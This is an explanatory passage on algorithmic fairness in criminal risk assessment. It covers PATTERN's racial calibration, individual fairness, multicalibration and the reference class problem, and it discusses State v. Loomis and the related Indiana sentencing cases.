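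The problem has grown over time. The 2021 review, published by the Office of Justice Programs, found that the general tool overstated Black men's risk by only 0.5 points among people released in 2014 and 2015, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overstatement rose to 3.0 points for 2017 releases and 6.6 for 2019. As with the Illinois parole tables, the people PATTERN assesses have become less like those it was built on.

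### Attempts to correct PATTERN

One correction would be to add or subtract points by race. Using the 2014 and 2015 releases, the 2021 review calculated that matching white men's predictions on the general tool would require subtracting 1.4 points for Black men, 3.4 for Hispanic men and 13.5 for Asian men, and adding 15.2 for Native American men. With today's cut-off of 40 for medium risk, a Native American man with 30 points would rise to about 45 and lose the extra credits because of his race.

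The underprediction may partly reflect missing records. According to the same review, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national police network until recently. If so, some Native American men have longer records than PATTERN counts. Adding 15 points to everyone's score would correct the average by penalizing men whose records were already complete.

The Justice Department has preferred changes that apply to everyone. Before releasing the January 2020 version, it dropped two items that it thought would worsen racial disparities, according to the National Institute of Justice. In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cut-offs on the general tools. Medium risk for women, for example, now starts at 39 points instead of 35. NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners* reports that the department left its assessment of violent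 risk unchanged.

Men released in 2017 were scored with the old cut-offs and men released in 2019 with the new ones, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the effect. The false positive rate fell from 50 to 41 per cent for Black men and from 24 to 19 per cent for white men. The gap shrank by four percentage points, but Black men who did not reoffend were still about twice as likely as white men who did not reoffend to be in a higher-risk category. The share of reoffenders placed in a lower-risk category rose by nine points among both Black and white men. Raising the threshold spared many people a needless high rating without treating anyone differently by race, but it did not improve calibration because it did not change the scores.

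Predicting convictions instead of arrests might help if unequal policing causes some of the error. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the necessary data. As of the 2023 review, it was unclear when the data would be ready.

In November 2025 the official reviewers still described PATTERN as poorly calibrated by race. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, presented a way to choose new weights. They use logistic regression with an added penalty that grows when people of different races with the same score have different rearrest rates, and an adjustable setting controls how much the penalty counts. They also require that a worse criminal record raise the score and that more rehabilitation programmes lower it, since balancing the races could otherwise produce weights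 that reward the wrong behaviour.

The new weights improved calibration but slightly reduced accuracy. The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender fell from 78 to 77 per cent overall, and from 77 to 75 per cent among Hispanic people. Race affects the choice of weights but is not an input to the scoring formula, so two prisoners with the same record would get the same score. This avoids the most obvious objection to race-specific thresholds, though a court might still ask whether choosing weights for their racial effects is disparate treatment.

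Hester and colleagues warn that forcing perfect calibration would produce a tool that assigns everyone the average rearrest rate. This limit applies to scores that ignore race. A tool that used race could match each group's rearrest rates and still distinguish between individuals, but it would have to give some prisoners more points than others with identical records.

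## Dividing people into finer groups: individual fairness and multicalibration

A tool that is perfectly calibrated for each race can still be badly wrong about smaller groups. Suppose a county has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, who reoffend at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| White | 30% | 70% | 50% |
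| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a tool gives every defendant a score of 0.5, and half of the defendants of each race and each sex reoffend, the score is calibrated by both race and sex. But it can still overstate the risk of Black women and white men by 20 percentage points and understate the risk of Black men and white women by the same amount.

The obvious remedy is to divide people into finer groups. If that worked well enough, scores might eventually describe individuals, and the complaint that they judge people by the records of others would be much weaker. Computer scientists have tried comparing people in pairs and checking calibration in a very large number of groups.

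### Overlapping groups

Intersectional bias is unfairness that appears only in combinations of categories, such as race and sex together. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart 2022) shows that a tool can pass the main fairness tests for race and for sex separately but fail them for combinations of the two. Removing some forms of bias between the groups in one classification can also make it impossible to remove them in another, even if the tests have to hold only approximately. In Broward County, the gap in error rates between women and men was about as large as the widely reported racial gap.

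It is also hard to say in advance which classifications matter. Stewart borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a ruler persecutes everyone born between nine and ten in the morning, so that the hour of someone's birth matters a great deal.

Checking every combination of traits can leave little data for each one. Wu and colleagues point out that a survey might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. That makes 840 combinations, and ProPublica's sample of 7,214 defendants would average fewer than nine people in each.

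### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard that doesn't mention groups. They were worried about statistical parity, which requires the same share of each group to receive each outcome. A firm could meet that requirement by interviewing the right number of minority candidates while overlooking the best ones. Their alternative, individual fairness, requires an institution to treat any two people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for the decision:

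$$D(M(x),M(y)) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair of people } x \text{ and } y$$

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between the two people, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are completely different. *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the institution's rule assigns to the possible outcomes for *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. If a court can only detain or release, *D* can be the difference between two defendants' chances of detention. Two defendants at a distance of 0.1 may have chances of 50 and 60 per cent, but not 50 and 70. The institution can choose whichever rule best suits its purposes, provided that the rule satisfies the condition for every pair.

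An ordinary threshold usually violates this condition. If a court detains everyone with a score above 0.5, it is certain to detain someone at 0.51 and release someone at 0.49, though the two are almost alike. To comply, the court would have to use a lottery in which the chance of detention rises gradually with risk. Applying the condition to the scores themselves is easier, but doesn't restrict how the court uses them.

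Individual fairness also permits large gaps between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that if each Black defendant is paired with a white defendant so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, that average is the largest difference in detention rates the condition allows. If the average is 0.2, one group's rate can be up to 20 percentage points higher than the other's. Whether a gap that large is acceptable depends on whether the distances are right.

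### Who decides which people are similar?

Dwork and colleagues called justifying the assumption that such a measure of similarity is available one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They imagined that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose a measure, publish it and revise it in response to criticism. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) suggests asking a fair-minded person to compare people with a few representative cases, then using the answers to estimate how similar the other pairs are. According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), researchers have learned a measure of similarity from human judgments about people in the COMPAS data.

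But people can disagree about what makes two defendants alike, and asking more people won't necessarily settle the question. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people have different but reasonable theories of what it is. Suppose two men have equally serious histories of offending, but one has more arrests because he lives where police make more stops. They are far apart on a measure based on arrests but close together on one based on conduct. Someone has to decide which measure is fair before the formula is useful.

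Fleisher (2021) makes this one of four objections in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* He compares two universities. One uses a system that has learned to prefer white applicants because racism makes it harder for Black students to succeed there. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset disadvantage. Both can satisfy the condition if each uses a measure of similarity that fits its policy. The condition therefore doesn't explain why the policies are morally different. Fleisher accepts that it can still help an institution apply a moral judgment consistently once someone has made it.

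Another objection is that treating similar people similarly isn't enough. Suppose a tool satisfies the condition, and its makers then add 0.3 to everyone's score. Two people who had scores of 0.2 and 0.3 now have 0.5 and 0.6. They are still 0.1 apart, so the tool still passes, but everyone can complain that their score is too high. Checking calibration would reveal this mistake, even though calibration is a group test.

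This example also shows that individual fairness, despite its name, is a comparative standard. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) build this into their definition in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, treating unfairness as something a person can demonstrate by pointing to how someone else fared. They regard whether a single decision is correct as a question of non-comparative justice. A defendant can therefore use the condition to object that a similar person went free, but not that the court was wrong about him.

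Fleisher also warns that the people who judge similarity may share prejudices. Averaging many answers removes random mistakes, but if most of these people see young Black men as more alike in dangerousness than they are, the average will preserve that error. Checking the results against group statistics could help reveal it.

His last objection is that some values have no common scale. A university committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her test score slightly, and the committee still can't choose. If being undecided meant that both women were equally far from the ideal applicant, Bridget's distance would have to equal Claire's both before and after the improvement. This is impossible, because the improvement brought Claire closer.

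This matters less for a tool that only predicts rearrest, which can measure the distance between two people by the difference in their probabilities of rearrest, than for a judge who has to weigh a defendant's risk against other considerations, such as the needs of children in the defendant's care. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one useful tool among several, and that clear violations of it are evidence of unfairness but don't define unfairness.

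### Binns on individual and group fairness

It may seem that a court has to choose between being fair to groups and being fair to individuals. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of measure don't rest on conflicting principles. Both can express the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, and both can express the idea that people shouldn't suffer for circumstances beyond their control. What matters is why the groups differ in the first place:

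| Assumed reason for the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare records as they are | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social conditions | Adjust records for the group's disadvantage | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college believes that adversity lowers the entrance test scores of applicants from one group by 100 points. It can treat someone from that group with 1,500 points as similar to someone from a second group with 1,600, or it can admit the same share of applicants from each group. A rejected applicant from the second group with 1,550 points may object to either policy. In Binns's view, this applicant is disputing the college's belief about how much adversity the first group faced.

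Binns is right that switching to an individual measure doesn't avoid questions about injustice. But agreeing on the cause of an injustice doesn't remove every conflict between group and individual fairness. If a court accepts that heavy policing adds one arrest to the average Black defendant's record, it might subtract one arrest from every Black defendant's total. Even if the average is right, that adjustment would be wrong for a Black man from a lightly policed suburb, who would benefit without needing it, and for a white man from a heavily policed neighborhood, whose record would stay uncorrected.

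Their complaint comes closer to what Binns calls individual justice, known in German law as *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* (justice in the particular case). It requires an official to assess each person on their own qualities and circumstances, including facts the rule-makers did not foresee. A tool that satisfies individual fairness still doesn't do this, because its scores come from data about earlier people with the same recorded features. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as a kind of generalization about very small groups. Anyone who thinks that generalizing about people is itself wrong has a reason to reject both kinds of measure and perhaps the tool. The defendant in *State v. Loomis* made a similar complaint about the use of group data at sentencing.

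### How multicalibration works

A less ambitious goal is to make scores accurate for as many groups as the data allow. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call their version of this goal multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The tool's designer first specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap. The collection could be every group defined by some combination of four recorded features, such as women under 25 with a pending charge and no previous conviction. A multicalibrated tool is approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group in the collection.

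The repair procedure can begin with almost any tool:

1. Choose a group from the collection and look at its members who have the same score.
2. Compare that score with the share of them who reoffended.
3. If the two differ by more than the permitted error, move those people's scores towards the actual share.
4. Repeat this with other groups and scores until no large error remains.

In the opening example, the procedure has nothing to correct if the collection contains only the two races and the two sexes. If the collection also contains their combinations, the procedure raises the scores of Black men from 0.5 to 0.7, because 70 per cent of the Black men with a score of 0.5 reoffended. It then corrects the scores of the other three groups.

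The process has to stop because each correction makes the tool more accurate. Moving the predictions for a quarter of the population by 0.2 reduces the average squared error by 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01. After all four corrections, the error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.21. It can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections of any given size is limited. The full algorithm also has to guard against chance patterns, because it keeps choosing new groups after seeing the results for earlier ones.

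Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Better calibration by race did slightly reduce accuracy with PATTERN, but in that study the scoring formula had to ignore race. A multicalibrated tool can give different scores to people who differ only in race if that fits the data. It has to do so in the opening example, since nothing else distinguishes Black men from white men. An American court might well treat this as a racial classification.

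### Why the groups have to stop somewhere

Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group. One possible group consists of exactly the people who won't reoffend, and calibration within that group would require a score of zero for everybody in it.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the limit with weather forecasts made a year ahead. A forecaster gives each of ten days an 80 per cent chance of rain in city A and a 20 per cent chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her two sunny days were as sunny as B's but had a much worse forecast. The complaint fails because nobody could have picked out those two days beforehand. By the same reasoning, a tool can't be expected to protect people who will not reoffend as a group, though ProPublica measured how that group was treated. The comparison is less reassuring when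 police activity has helped to produce a tool's forecast, since nothing done in city A affected its weather records.

Computing time is another limit. With 30 yes-or-no features, fixing the values of any four defines about 438,000 different groups. As the collection of groups gets larger, the number of past cases the algorithm needs grows slowly, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Shortcuts exist for some collections, though probably not for all. Individual fairness has a similar problem because, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) explains, a sample of people can't guarantee that the condition holds for every pair in the population.

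Multicalibration also can't make up for missing or misleading records. It can't identify the harmless residents of a dangerous neighbourhood from their addresses alone, and if it is trained on arrests, it makes the scores accurate only as predictions of arrest.

### Emily's score of 8

Even without these practical limits, someone would have to decide which group's rate applies to a particular person, because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of reoffending. The rates alone don't determine which one to use. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in the nineteenth century and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named.

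Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses this problem against the most popular argument for calibration, which is that it makes a score mean the same thing whichever group someone belongs to. Hedden and Long both defend calibration in roughly these terms. In Hu's example, the following shares of people with a score of 8 have the predicted outcome, and all eight groups are the same size:

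| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

If a score of 8 means an 80 per cent probability, the tool is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex, since the rate is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a score of 8. Her probability is 80 per cent based on her race or her age, 67.5 per cent based on her sex, and 70 per cent based on all three.

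Calibration by race therefore doesn't establish that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8. It would only if race were the right reference class for both, so that learning their age, sex or anything else would give no reason to change either estimate. That is very unlikely for two people, let alone for everyone a court scores. Hu adds that a court with a general method for finding the right reference class could look up each person's rate, and would no longer need calibration to interpret the scores.

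Adding more groups would help, but as long as the tool makes mistakes, some groups will remain miscalibrated. Hu accepts that multicalibration may improve predictions but denies that it makes everyone's scores mean the same thing.

### How a defender of calibration can answer

Calibration is a property of groups. It means that among people with a score of 8, a randomly chosen Black defendant and a randomly chosen white defendant are equally likely to reoffend. Hu thinks this does little to reassure the person being scored, because nobody is the average member of a group. A Black woman in the opening example gains nothing from knowing that the tool's errors about Black men offset its errors about her.

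Calibration is more promising as a check for one kind of mistake. Hedden suggested that it may be necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient. Miscalibration by race can still reveal the hidden double threshold that Long warned about, even if it doesn't establish any one person's risk. Hu agrees that her argument may not trouble people who value calibration as a diagnostic or who care about guarantees to groups.

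A tool can be miscalibrated for a group but accurate for a subgroup within it. The tool in Emily's example overstates women's risk on average, but Black women aged 35 with a score of 8 have the outcome exactly 80 per cent of the time. A court that lowered every woman's score would correct the average but make these women's scores wrong. Hu also objects to the idea, which Hedden relies on, that miscalibration by race means treating people differently because of their race. Most tools combine many features, and a statistical gap doesn't show that race is the reason a particular person's score is wrong.

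Another answer is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable figures. For Emily this gives 70 per cent, which seems the most sensible of the three estimates. But narrower groups contain fewer people, so their rates are less certain. If 700 of 1,000 people like Emily had the outcome, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 67 to 73 per cent. If the court adds more facts about her until only ten similar people are left, and seven of them had the outcome, the interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. A sensible compromise is often possible, but it depends on how much uncertainty one chooses to accept, and different makers can reasonably choose differently.

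### When equally accurate tools disagree

Those choices can change the result for a particular person without changing a tool's overall accuracy. Suppose 400 people fall into four groups of 100, and these numbers reoffend:

| | Same address all year | Moved during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 10 | 40 |
| Has no job | 40 | 70 |

One tool uses only employment, and gives people with jobs a score of 25 per cent and everyone else 55 per cent. Another uses only address, and gives 25 per cent to people who haven't moved and 55 per cent to those who have. Both are calibrated, and with a threshold of 50 per cent each makes 140 mistakes. Yet they classify half of the people differently. An unemployed man who hasn't moved is high risk according to the first tool and low risk according to the second, and a court couldn't use their accuracy to choose between them.

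Marx, Calmon and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), found such disagreements in real data on reoffending, including ProPublica's. These disagreements are a problem for anyone who defends a person's score by citing the tool's accuracy, since another tool with the same accuracy might have supported the opposite decision.

However, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein showed in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023) that when two models differ substantially about many people, the data can be used to prove at least one of them wrong and improve it. Here, 40 per cent of the unemployed people who stayed put reoffended, so scores of 55 and 25 are both wrong for that group. The same is true of people with jobs who moved. Changing both tools' scores to 40 per cent for these two groups would make them agree about everybody. But both would still be wrong about unemployed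 people who moved, giving them 55 per cent when 70 per cent reoffended. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that either model's score is a person's true risk.

It isn't clear that each person has a true risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that each person has "some true underlying probability" of the outcome, but they also describe it as the probability given all the information available to the algorithm. That second probability can change when the information does. If the county starts asking about drug use, the unemployed people who stayed put might divide into some with a 20 per cent rate and others with a 60 per cent rate. Each person's probability would then have changed, even though the people themselves were the same as before.

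Even if a person's risk is a physical fact, like the bias of one of Hedden's coins, we can't test it by repeating the trial many times, as we can with a coin. A defendant is released on a particular day only once, and either reoffends or doesn't. If facts that nobody knows already determine the outcome, the true probability is 0 or 1, and every score in between reflects ignorance. Hedden avoids claiming that a defendant has a hidden number by treating probabilities outside games of chance as the degrees of belief of a reasonable person who knows how the algorithm works. But two reasonable people with different information can then assign different probabilities to the same defendant.

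If everyone has a true risk, a defendant can complain that his score misstates it, though he could hardly ever prove this. If risk always depends on the information used, he can only complain that the tool's maker left out something relevant, such as his steady job. A court can investigate that complaint by asking what was left out and why.

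## State v. Loomis: a defendant's claim to an individualized sentence

Eric Loomis went to prison after a Wisconsin judge cited his COMPAS scores, and he asked the state's highest court for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information about him as an individual. He said a secret formula built on other people's records could not provide that. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but limited how judges may use such scores.

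### The sentencing

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, and charged him as a repeat offender with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and two firearms offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets a judge consider them when choosing a sentence. The maximum sentence for the two offences he admitted was 17 and a half years.

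The presentence report, which gives a judge background on the offender, included a COMPAS assessment. Loomis scored high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nonetheless told the judge, Scott Horne, that the scores were factors in determining the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision, and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

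Loomis asked Horne for a new hearing. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS had not been designed for decisions about imprisonment and that judges who used it could badly overestimate a person's risk. Horne replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have given the same sentence without them. All seven justices of the supreme court upheld his decision.

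### The secret formula

Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor Horne could find out how it weighed his answers. Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. The US Supreme Court found a denial of due process because the defendant had no chance to "deny or explain" that information. Loomis argued that he couldn't deny or explain a score either without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it.

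Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin court, thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis and Horne had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's past, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

This lets a defendant challenge the inputs but not the formula. Suppose a man agrees that police arrested him 12 times but shows that they released him without charge after eight of the arrests. He can tell the judge this, but neither can work out whether his score should fall from 9 to 8 or from 9 to 4. The PSA's points are public, so with that tool they could at least calculate his score with different inputs.

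Loomis could not see the COMPAS formula, but a secret formula can still be accurate, and outsiders can test it by comparing scores with later arrests, as ProPublica did. Wisconsin had not completed such a study of its own population, and the results from other states were mixed. New York found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found that the general risk scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale didn't.

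The justices had trouble understanding COMPAS too. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered its scores.

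Abrahamson also cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that result holds generally, a state could require a public formula without losing accuracy, so the case for allowing a secret one is weak.

### Other people's records

Wisconsin's courts have called individualized sentencing a "cornerstone" of the state's criminal law. Loomis argued that data about groups couldn't produce such a sentence. The court accepted much of his premise, agreeing that COMPAS can identify "groups of high-risk offenders" but not a particular high-risk individual. The state's corrections department had warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would get a medium or high risk score for violence even if he had never been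 violent.

The court answered that judges are free to disagree with a score. The corrections department expected its staff to do so in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool couldn't take into account. The court thought that making a score the determinative factor in a sentence would raise a due process problem. But it thought a score considered alongside other evidence would give the judge more complete information and so help to individualize the sentence.

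These two positions are hard to reconcile. If a high score is no evidence about Loomis in particular, it can't help a judge tailor a sentence to him. If it is some evidence about him, as actuarial inference assumes, it fails to identify him as high-risk only in the sense that the evidence is uncertain. Horne's own reasoning from Loomis's record is uncertain in the same way, since past failures on supervision are a bad sign largely because people who have failed before often fail again. The court needed to explain why a judge may generalize like this but a tool may not, a question that Jorgensen and other philosophers have since taken up.

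Horne also risked counting the same facts twice. According to Northpointe's guide, COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history. Horne cited Loomis's record and scores as separate reasons, and later said the scores reinforced his other findings. But a score calculated from 12 arrests can't independently confirm a conclusion a judge has drawn from the same arrests. It might still show how strongly such a record predicts reoffending, which is useful to a judge who knows the record is already part of the score.

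### What a score may and may not decide

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting conditions of supervision. It barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe, and the judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

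The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. Whether someone goes to prison often depends on whether supervision would be safe, so a judge who uses a score to assess the safety of supervision is also using it to help decide on prison. One way to reconcile the two uses would be to let judges use scores only as a reason to keep someone out of prison. The court didn't adopt that reading, and it upheld a sentence in which the judge had cited high scores when ruling out probation.

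It is also unclear what makes a score determinative. Suppose a judge rules out probation for anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 50 per cent. She estimates a man's chance at 45 per cent from his file, then raises her estimate to 55 after seeing his high score. The score was only one of many things she considered, but without it he would have got probation. If that makes the score determinative, judges may consider scores only when doing so doesn't change the sentence. If it doesn't, a judge can send someone to prison because of a score as long as she can list other reasons. She nearly always can, because every sentencing involves a crime and many involve a long record.

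The court avoided this problem because Horne had said that the sentence would have been the same. It concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight", which is hard to reconcile with what he told Loomis at sentencing. He may well have been right about the outcome, since he also believed the prosecution's account of the shooting. But a judge who says afterwards whether the scores changed the sentence has to reconstruct his own reasoning, and a defendant has almost no way to test the answer.

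Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. This distinction doesn't help the judge in the example, who weighed the score with other factors and reached a decision that depended on it.

The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to state the limits on its use and include these cautions:

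- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or determines scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
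- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that COMPAS's developer had said he didn't design it for sentencing. The court expected officials to revise the list of cautions about the tool as new research appeared.

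### Identical answers from a man and a woman

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex.

These methods could push a man's score in opposite directions. Suppose a man and a woman have the same raw total, higher than those of 60 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women. If COMPAS ranks people within their own sex, the man will get the lower score. Such a ranking also hides some of the difference in risk between the sexes. The court didn't settle which method COMPAS used but concluded that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

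Its main argument was that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both. That is right if the difference remains among people who give the same answers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women give identical answers, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women reoffend:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate of reoffending | 50% | 30% |
| Score from a tool that ignores sex | 40% | 40% |
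| Score from a tool that uses sex | 50% | 30% |

The tool that ignores sex overstates the women's risk by 10 percentage points and understates the men's by the same amount. The tool that uses sex is calibrated for both, but it scores a man and a woman with identical records 20 points apart. No tool can avoid both problems for these 200 people, because calibration by sex requires different scores for men and women with the same record, which equal treatment rules out. More questions would help if the answers explained why the women reoffend less, but the conflict would remain unless they explained the entire difference.

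Who benefits when a tool uses sex as a factor depends on the threshold. If the court classes everyone above 35 per cent as high risk, the tool that ignores sex flags all 200 people, including 70 women who won't reoffend. Using sex spares those women. If the threshold is 45 per cent, the tool that ignores sex flags nobody, while the tool that uses sex flags all 100 men, half of whom won't reoffend. If COMPAS counted being male against Loomis, the greater accuracy would not have benefited him, although the court wrote that greater accuracy benefits defendants.

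Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had defended the law with statistics about young men. *Craig* was an equal protection case, but Loomis had made only a due process claim, so the Wisconsin court didn't decide whether equal protection allows a state to score men and women differently at sentencing.

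The court also found that Loomis hadn't proved that Horne relied on sex, because Horne gave other reasons for the sentence. But if being male raised Loomis's scores, it affected one of those reasons, whether or not Horne thought about it. Accuracy also can't fully justify including sex. Roggensack noted that due process forbids judges to rely on race or sex, and a state could use the same argument to include race if that improved predictions. Equal protection law might justify treating race and sex differently, since courts review racial classifications more strictly, but the court didn't address equal protection.

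### Rhodes and Malenchik

Indiana's courts had already disagreed about whether scores undermine individualized sentencing. In *Randell R. Rhodes, Jr. v. State of Indiana* (2008), the Indiana Court of Appeals reviewed a 30-year sentence for dealing cocaine. The trial judge had counted Rhodes's score of 25 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a 54-item risk questionnaire, as an aggravating factor, or a reason for a harsher sentence.

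The appeals court held that this was improper because using such a score "undercuts the trial court's responsibility to craft an appropriate, individualized sentence". It also objected that the questionnaire covered matters the judge had already considered, such as criminal history and employment, and others of doubtful value, such as leisure. It upheld the sentence anyway because it was confident the judge would have imposed the same 30 years without the score.

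The Indiana Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, who was 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The judge mentioned his high LSI-R score and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. The supreme court held that judges may consider such scores, and "if possible" should, when deciding whether to suspend a sentence or how to design probation and treatment. It did not object to a score repeating other evidence, since presentence reports often repeat information. It also did not object to the use of family and economic circumstances, which state law already required those reports to cover.

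But it agreed with the appeals court that a score can't be an aggravating or mitigating factor and can't determine the length of a sentence. One reason was that the officer who fills in the LSI-R makes subjective judgments, about matters such as attitude, that the judge may not share. Another was the statement in the tool's manual that it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarizes a case from the same day in which a defendant wanted a relatively low score to count in his favour. Under *Malenchik*, it couldn't count as a mitigating factor.

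Indiana's distinction between the length of a sentence and how someone serves it is easier to apply than Wisconsin's rule about determinative factors, but it can still allow a score a great deal of influence. If a judge sentences someone to six years and, because of a high score, refuses to suspend two of them, the sentence is still six years, but the person may spend up to two more years in prison.

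Rhodes, Malenchik and Loomis all lost for much the same reason. Each appellate court found that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. A rule against giving scores too much weight will rarely help a defendant if appellate courts can uphold the sentence on other grounds.

### Whether the warnings work

Wisconsin's approach depends heavily on judges taking the cautions seriously. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the cautions probably won't have much effect. They don't indicate how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are, and most judges don't know enough about the tool to decide how much to discount its scores. Judges also face pressure to use the scores, and seeing a score can influence them even if they distrust it, a bias known as anchoring. The comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or limiting their use until researchers have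 studied them more. Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) argues that the court failed to protect due process rights. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

The caution about minority offenders shows how hard it would be to act on the warnings. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have high scores, but people of both races with the same score reoffended at similar rates. A judge who lowered her risk estimate for every Black defendant might therefore be less accurate, and would be treating people differently by race. She could not tell from the caution whether the court wanted her to do that.

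Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in fifty past cases where the researchers knew what the defendants went on to do. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but did not change their decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Putting the warnings in simple language made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

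Participants became less likely to follow the tool only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. Even then, they tended to reject its advice when it was closer to the truth. This suggests that a warning can make people trust a tool less without helping them recognize which scores are unreliable.

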